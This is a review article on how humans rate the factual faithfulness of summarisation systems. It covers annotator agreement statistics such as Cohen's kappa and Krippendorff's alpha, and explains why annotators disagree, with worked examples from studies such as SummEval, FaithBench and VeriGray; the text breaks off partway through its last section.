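# Human factuality rankings of summarisation systems, annotator disagreement and system-level correlation

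## What is being ranked, and how is agreement between annotators measured?

A summarisation system is a program that produces a short version of a longer document. Nearly all current systems are neural language models. Their summaries usually read well but can contain statements that the source document does not support, such as a wrong age or an invented name or sum of money. To find out which system makes the fewest such errors, researchers ask annotators (crowd workers, trained readers or experts) to check summaries against the source documents, then rank the systems by the results. Annotators often disagree about the same summary, so a second team that repeats the study with different annotators may get a different ranking.

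### A typical study

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each of 500 BBC news articles. Adding the journalist's own summary sentence for each article made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. For every pair, three trained annotators marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three had marked some word in it. BertS2S, a system built on the pretrained language model BERT, came first with 26.9% faithful summaries, followed by PtGen (24.7%), TConvS2S (21.5%) and TranS2S (20.7%). The gap between first and second place is about 11 summaries in 500.

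Other teams ask annotators for ratings instead of marks. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of 100 articles from 16 systems and had three experts and five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including faithfulness. The systems' average faithfulness scores from the experts ranged from 3.27 to 4.99, but ten systems scored between 4.90 and 4.99. In a third method, annotators compare summaries of the same document and pick the best and the worst.

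Most studies are smaller than these two. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations from papers published between 2017 and 2019. Nearly half compared three or four systems, and the most common sample was 20 to 34 documents. The papers did not give the total number of annotators for 58 of the 95 evaluations. Only eight evaluations assessed faithfulness, though interest in it has grown a great deal since.

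### Faithfulness, factual correctness and the strict rule

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if the source document supports every statement in it. A statement is factually correct if it is true of the world, whether or not the document supports it. Maynez and colleagues give an example from an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the year does not appear in the article, so the detail is factually correct but unfaithful. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but incorrect.

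Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include true information that its source document doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues argue that it may, and they ran a second round in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google. When they counted true but unsupported summaries as acceptable, the share of acceptable summaries rose to 34.7% for BertS2S and 27.3% for PtGen. The order stayed the same, but BertS2S's lead grew from 2.2 points to 7.4. Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, use a stricter definition that ignores real-world truth because, they argue, judgments of truth depend on what the judge knows and believes. This narrows the annotator's job to checking the summary against the document.

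Under the usual definition, a single unsupported statement makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) formalises this rule by labelling each sentence 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, then taking the minimum as the summary's label. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one gets a 0, although the average label is 0.67. Most datasets have only one human label per summary, so the annotator has to apply the rule mentally while reading.

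The strict rule specifies how to combine judgments about sentences, but not those from different annotators. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to mark a word before they called a summary unfaithful, and counted about 23% of their 2,500 summaries as faithful. Honovich and colleagues reused the same annotations but took a majority vote on whether each summary was free of unsupported content, and counted 10.2% as faithful.

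### Two news datasets

Most of the evidence comes from two English datasets. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, was originally built for question answering. Journalists at the two outlets had written bullet-point highlights for their stories. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati and colleagues (2016) joined each story's bullets in their original order to make a summary. The summaries average three to four sentences and about 50 words.

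*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset built from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's introductory sentence is used as the summary, and the rest as the document. The summaries average 23 words and reword the source far more heavily than those in CNN/DailyMail. About 83% of their two-word sequences do not occur in the article, compared with 54% for CNN/DailyMail.

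XSum uses each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. In a sample of 500 XSum articles, Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these sentences. Systems trained on such examples learn to add unsupported content too, so unfaithful summaries are common in many XSum studies. They can be rare in CNN/DailyMail studies. In the SummEval data, which come from CNN/DailyMail, all three experts gave the top faithfulness score to 81.6% of the summaries, according to Honovich and colleagues. The error rate also depends on the choice of systems and the labelling procedure. In QAGS, another collection that Honovich and colleagues reused, the faithful share was 48.1% for CNN/DailyMail and 48.5% for XSum.

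### The table of scores

Whatever the protocol, the result is a table with one row per system and one column per document. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, write it as a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $z_i^j$ is the human score for the summary that system $i$ wrote of document $j$. The score of a system is the average of its row:

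$$\bar z_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_i^j$$

An invented example with three systems and four documents, where 1 means faithful, looks like this:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The ranking is A, B, C, but it does not hold for every document. B did better than A on document 3, and C did better than B on document 2. Each cell usually combines the judgments of several annotators, which the table does not show separately. A change to one cell, such as B's score on document 1, can leave B and C tied. Real tables are larger, and SummEval's has 1,600 cells, but many rankings depend on averages that are about as close together, relative to the noise, as those of B and C.

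Researchers use such tables to rank systems directly, as Maynez and colleagues did, and to validate automatic metrics, which are programs that score summaries without a human. These metrics are in demand because human evaluation is slow. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) says that judging even 100 summaries per system can take up to several weeks, and that the scores may change with the annotators.

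To validate a metric, researchers run it on the same summaries, producing a second table $X$ of the same shape, and measure how closely $X$ follows $Z$. They can correlate the row averages (system-level correlation) or the scores within each column (summary-level correlation). When Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, tested a new metric on the SummEval data at system level, averaging reduced the 1,600 cells to 16 pairs of averages. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of language models as judges, instead treats the mean of three annotators' ratings for each summary as the right answer. Both approaches use the human scores as the standard, so errors in those scores affect how the metric is rated. For example, a metric that puts two systems in the right order scores lower if the annotators put them in the wrong order.

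### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Before relying on such scores, researchers usually report how far the annotators agreed. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of summaries to which two annotators gave the same label. It can mislead badly when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 summaries, each flags 10 as unfaithful, and they share 5 of those:

| | Second: unfaithful | Second: faithful | Total |
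|---|---|---|---|
| First: unfaithful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First: faithful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 5 + 85 = 90 of the 100 summaries, so raw agreement is 90%. But a second annotator who labelled all the summaries faithful without reading them would also have agreed with the first on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_c$ to expect if both annotators had handed out their labels at random, each at their own usual rate:

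$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

In the example, both annotators would flag the same summary by chance with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, compared with 0 for the annotator who never reads the summaries.

When errors are rare, chance agreement is high, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Here chance agreement is 82%, which is 18 percentage points below perfect agreement, and the 10 disagreements account for more than half of that gap. If each annotator had flagged 50 summaries, again with 10 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

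The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed in 88% of cases on whether the dog was fit for breeding. Almost every dog passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the team altered the data to make passes and failures about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two annotators, has the same weakness, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) finds in all kappa-type coefficients.

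Some statisticians see this as a defect and prefer an adjusted kappa, $2p_o - 1$, which ignores how common the labels are. It would give the two summary annotators 0.80, which seems too generous for faithfulness. The study is about the rare label, and only half of the two annotators' 20 flags fell on a summary that the other had also flagged. A kappa of 0.44 reflects this better than 90% or 0.80 does. However, kappa does not support direct comparison between datasets with very different error rates, since a lower value may reflect rarer errors rather than less careful annotators. Verbal grades such as "slight" or "good" agreement do not help, because, as Kowalska and colleagues point out, the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

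### Krippendorff's alpha

Basic kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits yes-or-no labels better than ratings. Krippendorff's alpha takes into account how far apart the ratings are. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. On an interval scale, alpha weights each disagreement by its squared distance, so ratings of 1 and 5 count sixteen times as much as ratings of 4 and 5. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, which makes it useful for crowdsourced studies where each worker sees only some of the summaries.

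For the 100 summaries above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, and rare errors affect it in the same way. Alpha also depends on the type of scale the researcher assumes, so values from two studies may not be directly comparable. In Krippendorff's worked example, with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as category names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as points on an interval scale.

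### Split-half reliability

Kappa and alpha measure how much annotators agree on the scores of individual summaries. A ranking depends on averages over many summaries, so *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) also reports split-half reliability for whole systems.

Steen and Markert measure split-half reliability by randomly dividing the judgments into two halves that share neither annotators nor documents. They average each system's scores within each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a mean correlation. In one of their experiments, 60 crowd workers rated the coherence of summaries (how well the sentences fit together) from four systems and from human writers. Alpha was only 0.22, but split-half reliability was 0.96. Reliability can be high when alpha is low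 because individual annotators' harshness and mistakes largely cancel out in an average over many people and documents, provided that they do not affect one system more than the others.

A high correlation between the two halves can be misleading. With only four or five systems, one that is clearly worse than the others can keep the correlation high even when the order of the rest differs between halves. The correlation also does not detect errors that annotators share. If they all overlook the same kind of unsupported statement, the two halves will produce similar rankings that favour whichever system makes such statements most often.

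## How far do annotators agree on which summaries are faithful?

Published agreement figures for faithfulness range from chance level (0) to perfect agreement (1), mainly because the studies measured different things. When annotators work independently and judge errors that real systems made, kappa or alpha usually falls between about 0.15 and 0.6. Most of the higher figures come from studies in which annotators revised their labels after comparing them, or looked for errors that researchers had planted. One well-known figure, 0.74, measures agreement between merged crowd labels and expert labels, and at least one later paper misreports it.

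### Merged crowd labels against experts

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how many crowd workers they needed for reliable labels. Each worker saw a news article beside its summary and marked every summary sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear, based on the article. The interface highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. Workers earned $0.20 per summary.

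Two annotators from the team's own lab labelled 50 summaries (140 sentences) and merged their labels into a gold standard. The team then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence. They took groups of workers of different sizes and merged each group's labels into one label per sentence using MACE, a statistical model that accounts for each worker's reliability. They then computed Cohen's kappa between the merged labels and the gold standard. Agreement was substantial with at least three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74.

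The team therefore used nine workers per summary when it compared three systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Under the strict rule, the shares of incorrect summaries were 8%, 25% and 26%.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) cite this experiment in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* as evidence that inter-annotator agreement reached a kappa of 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. Both numbers are slightly off, but the term "inter-annotator agreement" is the bigger mistake, because Falke and colleagues did not measure how much workers agreed with one another.

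The difference matters because extra workers improve the merged label without making any two workers agree more. Suppose that half of the sentences are faithful, and that each worker labels 80% of sentences correctly and makes mistakes independently of the others. Any two workers then agree on 68% of sentences, which is a kappa of 0.36, however many workers the study hires. A majority vote gets steadily closer to the truth:

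| Workers per sentence | Kappa between two workers | Kappa of the majority vote against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Agreement between individual annotators can be quite poor even when the kappa for merged labels is 0.74. The experiment is also more encouraging than the retelling suggests, since three workers were enough for substantial agreement with the experts.

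The real curve flattened well below the 0.96 in the example. Either the workers shared some mistakes, which voting can't remove, or the gold standard contained mistakes. Falke and colleagues did not report how often their two lab annotators agreed before their labels were merged, so it is hard to tell which. In a separate test, crowd workers compared 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence according to merged crowd labels. They preferred the incorrect sentence in 16% of the pairs.

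### Crowd workers against one another

Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowd workers for FactCC, their automatic faithfulness checker. They gave up because agreement and general quality were too low, and labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves. They published no agreement figure for the abandoned attempt.

They did publish an agreement figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, for a smaller experiment in which three Mechanical Turk crowdworkers judged each of 100 summary sentences. Rare errors cannot explain such a low value, because the team had chosen equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful sentences. When workers in a parallel run also saw passages that FactCC had highlighted as relevant, kappa rose to 0.25 and the work took 21% less time. Some of that rise may not reflect better judgment, since workers misled by the same highlight will also agree.

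Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, got better results from the same platform. Workers first had to pass a test of three real annotation tasks, which the team marked by hand. For each of 100 XSum summaries, three workers each decided whether there was an error and what kind it was. Extrinsic errors add information that is not in the article, and intrinsic errors misrepresent what the article says. Alpha was 0.53 for whether there was any error, 0.56 for extrinsic errors and only 0.19 for intrinsic ones.

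Alpha was lower for intrinsic errors (0.19) than for extrinsic errors (0.56) partly because intrinsic errors are rarer. In the full dataset, 59% of summaries had an extrinsic error and 22% had an intrinsic one. If the 100 summaries had similar rates, two workers disagreed about extrinsic errors roughly 22% of the time and about intrinsic errors roughly 28% of the time. If they had disagreed about intrinsic errors 22% of the time too, alpha for those errors would have been about 0.37. The rest of the drop, from 0.37 to 0.19, reflects more frequent disagreement. The workers also had to pick the article sentence that best supported their verdict, and their choices matched only 44% of the time.

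For the SummEval data, Fabbri and colleagues hired experienced workers with approval rates of at least 97% and collected five ratings of each summary. Alpha was 0.49 across all four qualities combined. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) later computed alpha separately for each quality and got between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four, including faithfulness.

That looks respectable beside the other crowd studies, but the workers' average scores had almost no correlation with those of the three experts. Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the problem:

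| Summary | Experts' faithfulness score | Crowd's faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Well written and faithful | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Contains factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Faithful but repetitive ("camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Crowd workers rated the summary with factual errors above a faithful one, apparently because the faithful one was badly written. Fabbri and colleagues noticed that the workers' scores were similar across all four qualities, and suggested that they let their general impression of a summary affect every rating. If all annotators do this, their scores will agree to some extent, but that agreement won't be about faithfulness.

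### Professional annotators

Better qualified annotators do not always agree more. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) employed professional linguistic annotators to check summaries of interviews and city council meetings. The annotators gave each sentence a yes-or-no label and explained in writing every error they flagged. Before the main work they had a practice session and several pilot rounds with individual feedback. On the subset that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was still only 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings.

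The written explanations showed that annotators often flagged sentences for faults other than unfaithfulness, such as leaving something out. The authors therefore reviewed the flags, without knowing which system had written each summary, and removed those they considered mistaken. The kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 measure agreement before this review, so the published labels are probably more reliable. Because the review was designed to remove false alarms, errors that the annotators overlooked could remain.

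Agreement was somewhat higher in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022). Three annotators checked 4,190 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports, using a list of seven error types. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. On average, 84% of annotators agreed with the majority label, though any majority of three people is at least 67%. The figures for FRANK, an earlier dataset of news summaries that used the same error types, were 0.58 and 91%.

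One of the lowest agreement figures, a kappa of 0.04, comes from *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which tested five systems that summarise groups of clinical trials. The team hired three candidates with medical training and compared each one's scores on 50 summaries with those of a co-author who is a doctor. Two candidates gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that were plainly wrong. The third reached a weighted kappa of 0.54 on factuality and was kept for the full study. Kappa fell to 0.04 when the co-author later checked another 50 summaries.

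The pilot figure was probably too high, because the team had picked the best of three candidates on a small sample. The 0.04 may also understate the agreement. The co-author scored the second batch 1.62 points higher on average on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa counts such an offset as disagreement, but an offset that is the same for every system leaves the ranking unchanged. The team reports that the two doctors' rankings of the systems broadly agreed. For example, both gave a system a higher average when the key trial findings were marked in its input than when they were not (3.46 against 2.92 from the hired doctor, 3.70 against 3.35 from the co-author). The co-author scored only 20 groups of trials, though, and the difference in those scores was not statistically significant.

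The doctors compared each summary with the conclusions that human reviewers had written about the same trials, rather than with the trial reports. A summary could match the reports and still score badly if the reviewers had read the evidence differently. So the kappas measure agreement on a task that is related to judging faithfulness but not quite the same.

### Agreement after discussion

The three SummEval experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation. In their first round, alpha across the four qualities was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues then let them see each other's ratings and asked them to recheck scores that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71.

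This second figure does not measure how far three experts would agree if they worked separately. The team encouraged the experts to stay critical, but an expert who sees that two colleagues gave the same score has an obvious reason to move towards it. The procedure also targeted the largest disagreements. Alpha squares the distance between ratings, so settling a few of these can raise it a great deal.

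Fabbri and colleagues did not publish a separate agreement figure for faithfulness, but others have computed it from the released scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha among the experts of 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance (whether the summary picks the important content). *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares each expert with the median of the other two and reports an average of 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.42 for relevance. Both analyses suggest that experts agree more easily on faithfulness than on most other qualities. But both appear to use the revised scores, since an alpha of 0.80 would be surprising in a first round with an overall alpha of 0.41.

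*FaithBench* shows an even larger effect of discussion. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators label passages in summaries by recent language models. Besides clear errors, annotators could mark a passage as "questionable" or as "benign", meaning unsupported but harmless. The team measured agreement on the worst label that each annotator gave in each summary. Alpha was as low as 0 before the annotators discussed their labels. Afterwards it was 0.75, 0.68 or 0.58, depending on which label classes the team included.

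The team deliberately selected difficult summaries, so the early figure doesn't reliably indicate how far annotators would agree on an ordinary sample. The final figures don't reliably indicate independent agreement either. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also criticises the definitions of the two in-between labels as too vague to ensure good annotation.

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), a study of summaries of product reviews, reports a similar rise. Alpha across all rated qualities rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second, and faithfulness was among the qualities with the highest agreement in both rounds. The explanation given is that annotators could check claims against product data. Looking up a product's specifications is easier than deciding what a long interview implies.

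### Planted errors

Several recent datasets report near-perfect agreement. Their annotators had an easier task, because the researchers had put the errors there on purpose.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) covers question answering and dialogue summaries in several languages. Two native speakers per language saw an original text next to an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced an error and, if so, what type. Average kappa was 0.83. These annotators could compare two short texts and look at what had changed, rather than having to search a long document for missing support.

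In *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian dataset, three annotators checked 4,000 summaries that were meant to contain errors, and a majority confirmed the error in 3,917 of them. Agreement was 0.91 on Gwet's AC1, which penalises disagreement on rare labels much less than kappa does. The two imaginary annotators in the first section, whose kappa was 0.44, would have an AC1 of 0.88. In a sample this unbalanced, kappa could be low even with an AC1 of 0.91.

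*LongNovel* (2026), a dataset of summaries of Chinese novels, reports kappas from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for four other error types, including wrong numbers and invented events. The same two language-technology researchers revised and labelled the summaries. They knew the material far better than a crowd worker seeing a summary for the first time, so perfect agreement between them is weak evidence of how such a worker would do.

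### Agreement on an overall ranking

A high agreement figure may also have nothing to do with faithfulness. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested a method for choosing the most faithful of several candidate summaries. For each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, three Mechanical Turk workers rated five summaries on factuality, informativeness and fluency, then ranked them from best to worst overall. The team reports agreement of 0.70, which it calls strong.

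The agreement figure of 0.70 is for the overall ranking, in which a worker could rank a summary first because it was informative or pleasant to read. There is no agreement figure for the factuality ratings, which were very close together. The four automatic methods averaged between 4.74 and 4.87 out of 5.

The way the team calculated the figure also inflates it. For each article, they computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for all three pairs of workers and kept only the highest value. They then averaged these values over the 50 articles. By a simple calculation, three people who ranked five summaries at random would score roughly 0.35 on this measure, rather than 0.

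### Which figures can be compared?

Even among studies of real errors and independent annotators, a higher coefficient need not mean that people gave the same answer more often. The table converts four of the figures above into approximate raw agreement, using the share of items with errors in each dataset:

| Study | Unit | Kappa or alpha | Share with errors | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
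| Kryściński and colleagues, no highlights | Sentence | 0.16 | 50% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, any error | Summary | 0.53 | 71% | 81% |
| *TOFUEVAL*, interviews | Sentence | 0.42 | about 20% | about 81% |
| *TOFUEVAL*, meetings | Sentence | 0.34 | about 18% | about 80% |

The professional linguists and the screened crowd workers gave matching answers about equally often, although their coefficients differ by 0.1 to 0.2.

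## Why do annotators disagree?

Annotators disagree mainly because they miss errors, apply different rules, or judge sentences that have two reasonable readings, only one of which the document supports. Better annotators and tools reduce missed errors, and clearer instructions settle which rules apply. Neither resolves an ambiguous sentence, but a study can record that it has two readings.

### Missed errors

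An annotator can judge how well a summary reads from the summary alone, but judging its faithfulness means finding the source passage behind every claim, which is slow with a long document. Current systems write fluently, so the wording rarely hints at which claim is wrong. Tone can also mislead annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive texts sounded and found that this affected how people annotated the errors in them.

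In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) show that readers can miss many errors in summaries. They collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for workers from the freelance platform Upwork and 45% for the authors.

For the main dataset, three Upwork workers labelled every sentence and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign of reliable labels. Three of the authors then labelled the summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, and new workers checked possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. After the authors removed the false alarms among GPT-4's suggestions, the total rose to 60, so the original workers had missed 25 unfaithful summaries despite their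 high agreement.

The errors they missed were often small. In one story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but in the summary one man does both. Only the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this. However, the total of 60 depends on the authors' judgment, and stories leave more to interpretation than news reports do.

Hurried readers also mark errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to check short hotel summaries, and only 24% passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors, 32 contained no error. The problem was worse for longer hotel descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers flagged details they could not find quickly. Inattention can therefore make a system look better or worse, depending on what annotators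 do when they can't find the evidence.

Published labels contain such mistakes too. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had language models label them again. Two of the authors checked the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The figure was 17% for the sample from the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues. The real share may be higher, because they did not check labels that the models agreed with.

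### Averaging bias

Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators often accept a summary with one bad sentence among several good ones, despite the strict rule, because most of it is right. They call this averaging bias. A single label for the whole summary doesn't show how the annotator chose it, so the team tested the idea indirectly. They had five open-weight language models label each sentence separately as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). For each summary, they took the minimum of these scores, to apply the strict rule, and the mean, to give partial credit. They then measured how well each correlated with the human label.

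With perfect judges and annotators who follow the strict rule, the minimum would match the human labels exactly and the mean would match them less well. If the mean does better, something else is going on. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five judges, together with the results of a manual audit:

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
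|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly marks one sentence as unfaithful in a faithful ten-sentence summary, the minimum score falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that their test works if the judges' error rate per sentence stays below a threshold, which depends on the length of the summaries and the share of faithful sentences. The threshold is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, any error rate below 50% is low enough.

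The team estimated the error rates by labelling every sentence in 25 summaries per benchmark. All the estimates were below the thresholds, but the samples were small. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimates range from 12% to 16%, and the 95% confidence intervals for all five judges extend past 17.5%, although the authors write that none does. The proof also assumes that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often, but the judges were instructed to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which encourages the false alarms that distort the minimum most.

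The two benchmarks with the most consistent results are weak evidence about people who annotate summaries. HaluEval's creators labelled the journalists' highlights faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions, so its labels are not human judgments. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, not summaries. On that benchmark, the scores of two of the five judges matched the human labels even better when the team took the maximum sentence score, a rule that accepts any text with one supported sentence.

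AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm contain summaries that people annotated, but on these datasets the mean won for only three judges, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues reply that a small margin does not rule out the bias. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when an averaging rule produced 60% of the labels.

The manual audit is more convincing than the correlations. The team looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of all summaries with that label in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. The team then checked flagged sentences from up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark. On AggreFact-Other, they judged 22 of 28 sentences unfaithful and found the other six too unclear to decide.

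Some of the confirmed errors are plain mistakes, such as a summary that said Barcelona were six points clear when the article described the team's manager as six games away from the title. Others are web page remnants, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which an annotator might sensibly ignore. The reviewers could also infer that all five judges had flagged the sentences they were shown, since only those sentences needed a label.

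The team found a similar pattern within sentences. They split sentences from two other datasets into about five claims each. For every judge, the mean claim score matched the human sentence labels better than the minimum did. They also audited ten suspicious sentences from each dataset and confirmed four errors in one and five in the other, including a wrong number for a council resolution.

Human labels could follow the mean even if annotators are not averaging. Suppose they apply the strict rule but notice each unfaithful sentence only half the time. They will pass 50% of the summaries with one unfaithful sentence, 25% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. Their labels will track the share of faithful sentences, just as they would if annotators forgave the occasional error. Reminding annotators of the strict rule would help only if they are forgiving errors they have seen. The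 audit shows that summaries labelled faithful can contain real errors, but it does not show which explanation is right.

### Unclear rules

Even careful annotators can disagree if their instructions leave something out, such as how much outside knowledge a summary may use. One golf article reported that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary turned this into six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket, so they would consider the claim supported by the article, but other readers may think it was made up.

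The example comes from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, which introduced VeriGray, a dataset of 2,044 labelled summary sentences. Its annotators followed a decision tree, which in simplified form looks like this:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, the label is No-Fact.
2. Does the document support it? If so, the label is Explicitly-Supported when the document contains an equivalent statement, and Implicitly-Supported when the reader has to infer it.
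3. Does the document contradict it? If so, the label is Contradicting.
4. Do the document and outside knowledge together support it? If so, the label is Out-Dependent, and the annotator must cite a reliable web page. If not, the label is Fabricated.

If a sentence has several readings that lead to different labels, the annotator records them all and marks the sentence Ambiguous. A sentence $s$ is Out-Dependent if the document $D$ does not imply it ($D \nvDash s$) but the document and external knowledge $E$ together do ($D \cup E \vDash s$). Knowledge of the language does not count as external. The Nicklaus sentence is therefore Out-Dependent, whether or not the annotator knows about golf.

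About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% contradicted the source or were fabricated, and 9% were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 6% contradicted the source or were fabricated, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate would therefore be about 6% in a study that accepts outside knowledge, but could be as high as 22% in one that forbids it. These rates may be higher than usual because the documents came from FaithBench, whose creators picked difficult ones.

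FaithBench's two borderline labels depend more on the annotator's taste than VeriGray's approach does. Bao and colleagues call an unsupported passage "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it up and a reader would accept or welcome it. They call a passage "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it is an error. VeriGray instead requires a source, which a second person can check.

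One summary, for example, called a July 2013 explosion at a plant the most recent one there. Two of three FaithBench annotators labelled this claim questionable. VeriGray labels it Out-Dependent because the article leaves open whether another explosion followed.

The choice of which labels count as errors can change the ranking. The table shows the share of summaries with errors for four of FaithBench's ten systems, with each system's rank in brackets:

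| System | Clear, unwanted errors only | Questionable passages also count | Benign passages also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (2) |

With only about 60 summaries per system, a move of one place means little. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to joint seventh when benign additions count as errors, because they were the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. Two teams with different rules on adding helpful background would disagree about this system, however carefully their annotators worked.

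Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for unclear cases in 14 existing fact-checking datasets, several of which contain summaries. Out of 1,749 statements, they examined 344 for which a language model had rejected the human label and given a convincing explanation. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of all statements) and that 159 statements were ambiguous (9.1%). They sorted the ambiguous statements by main cause:

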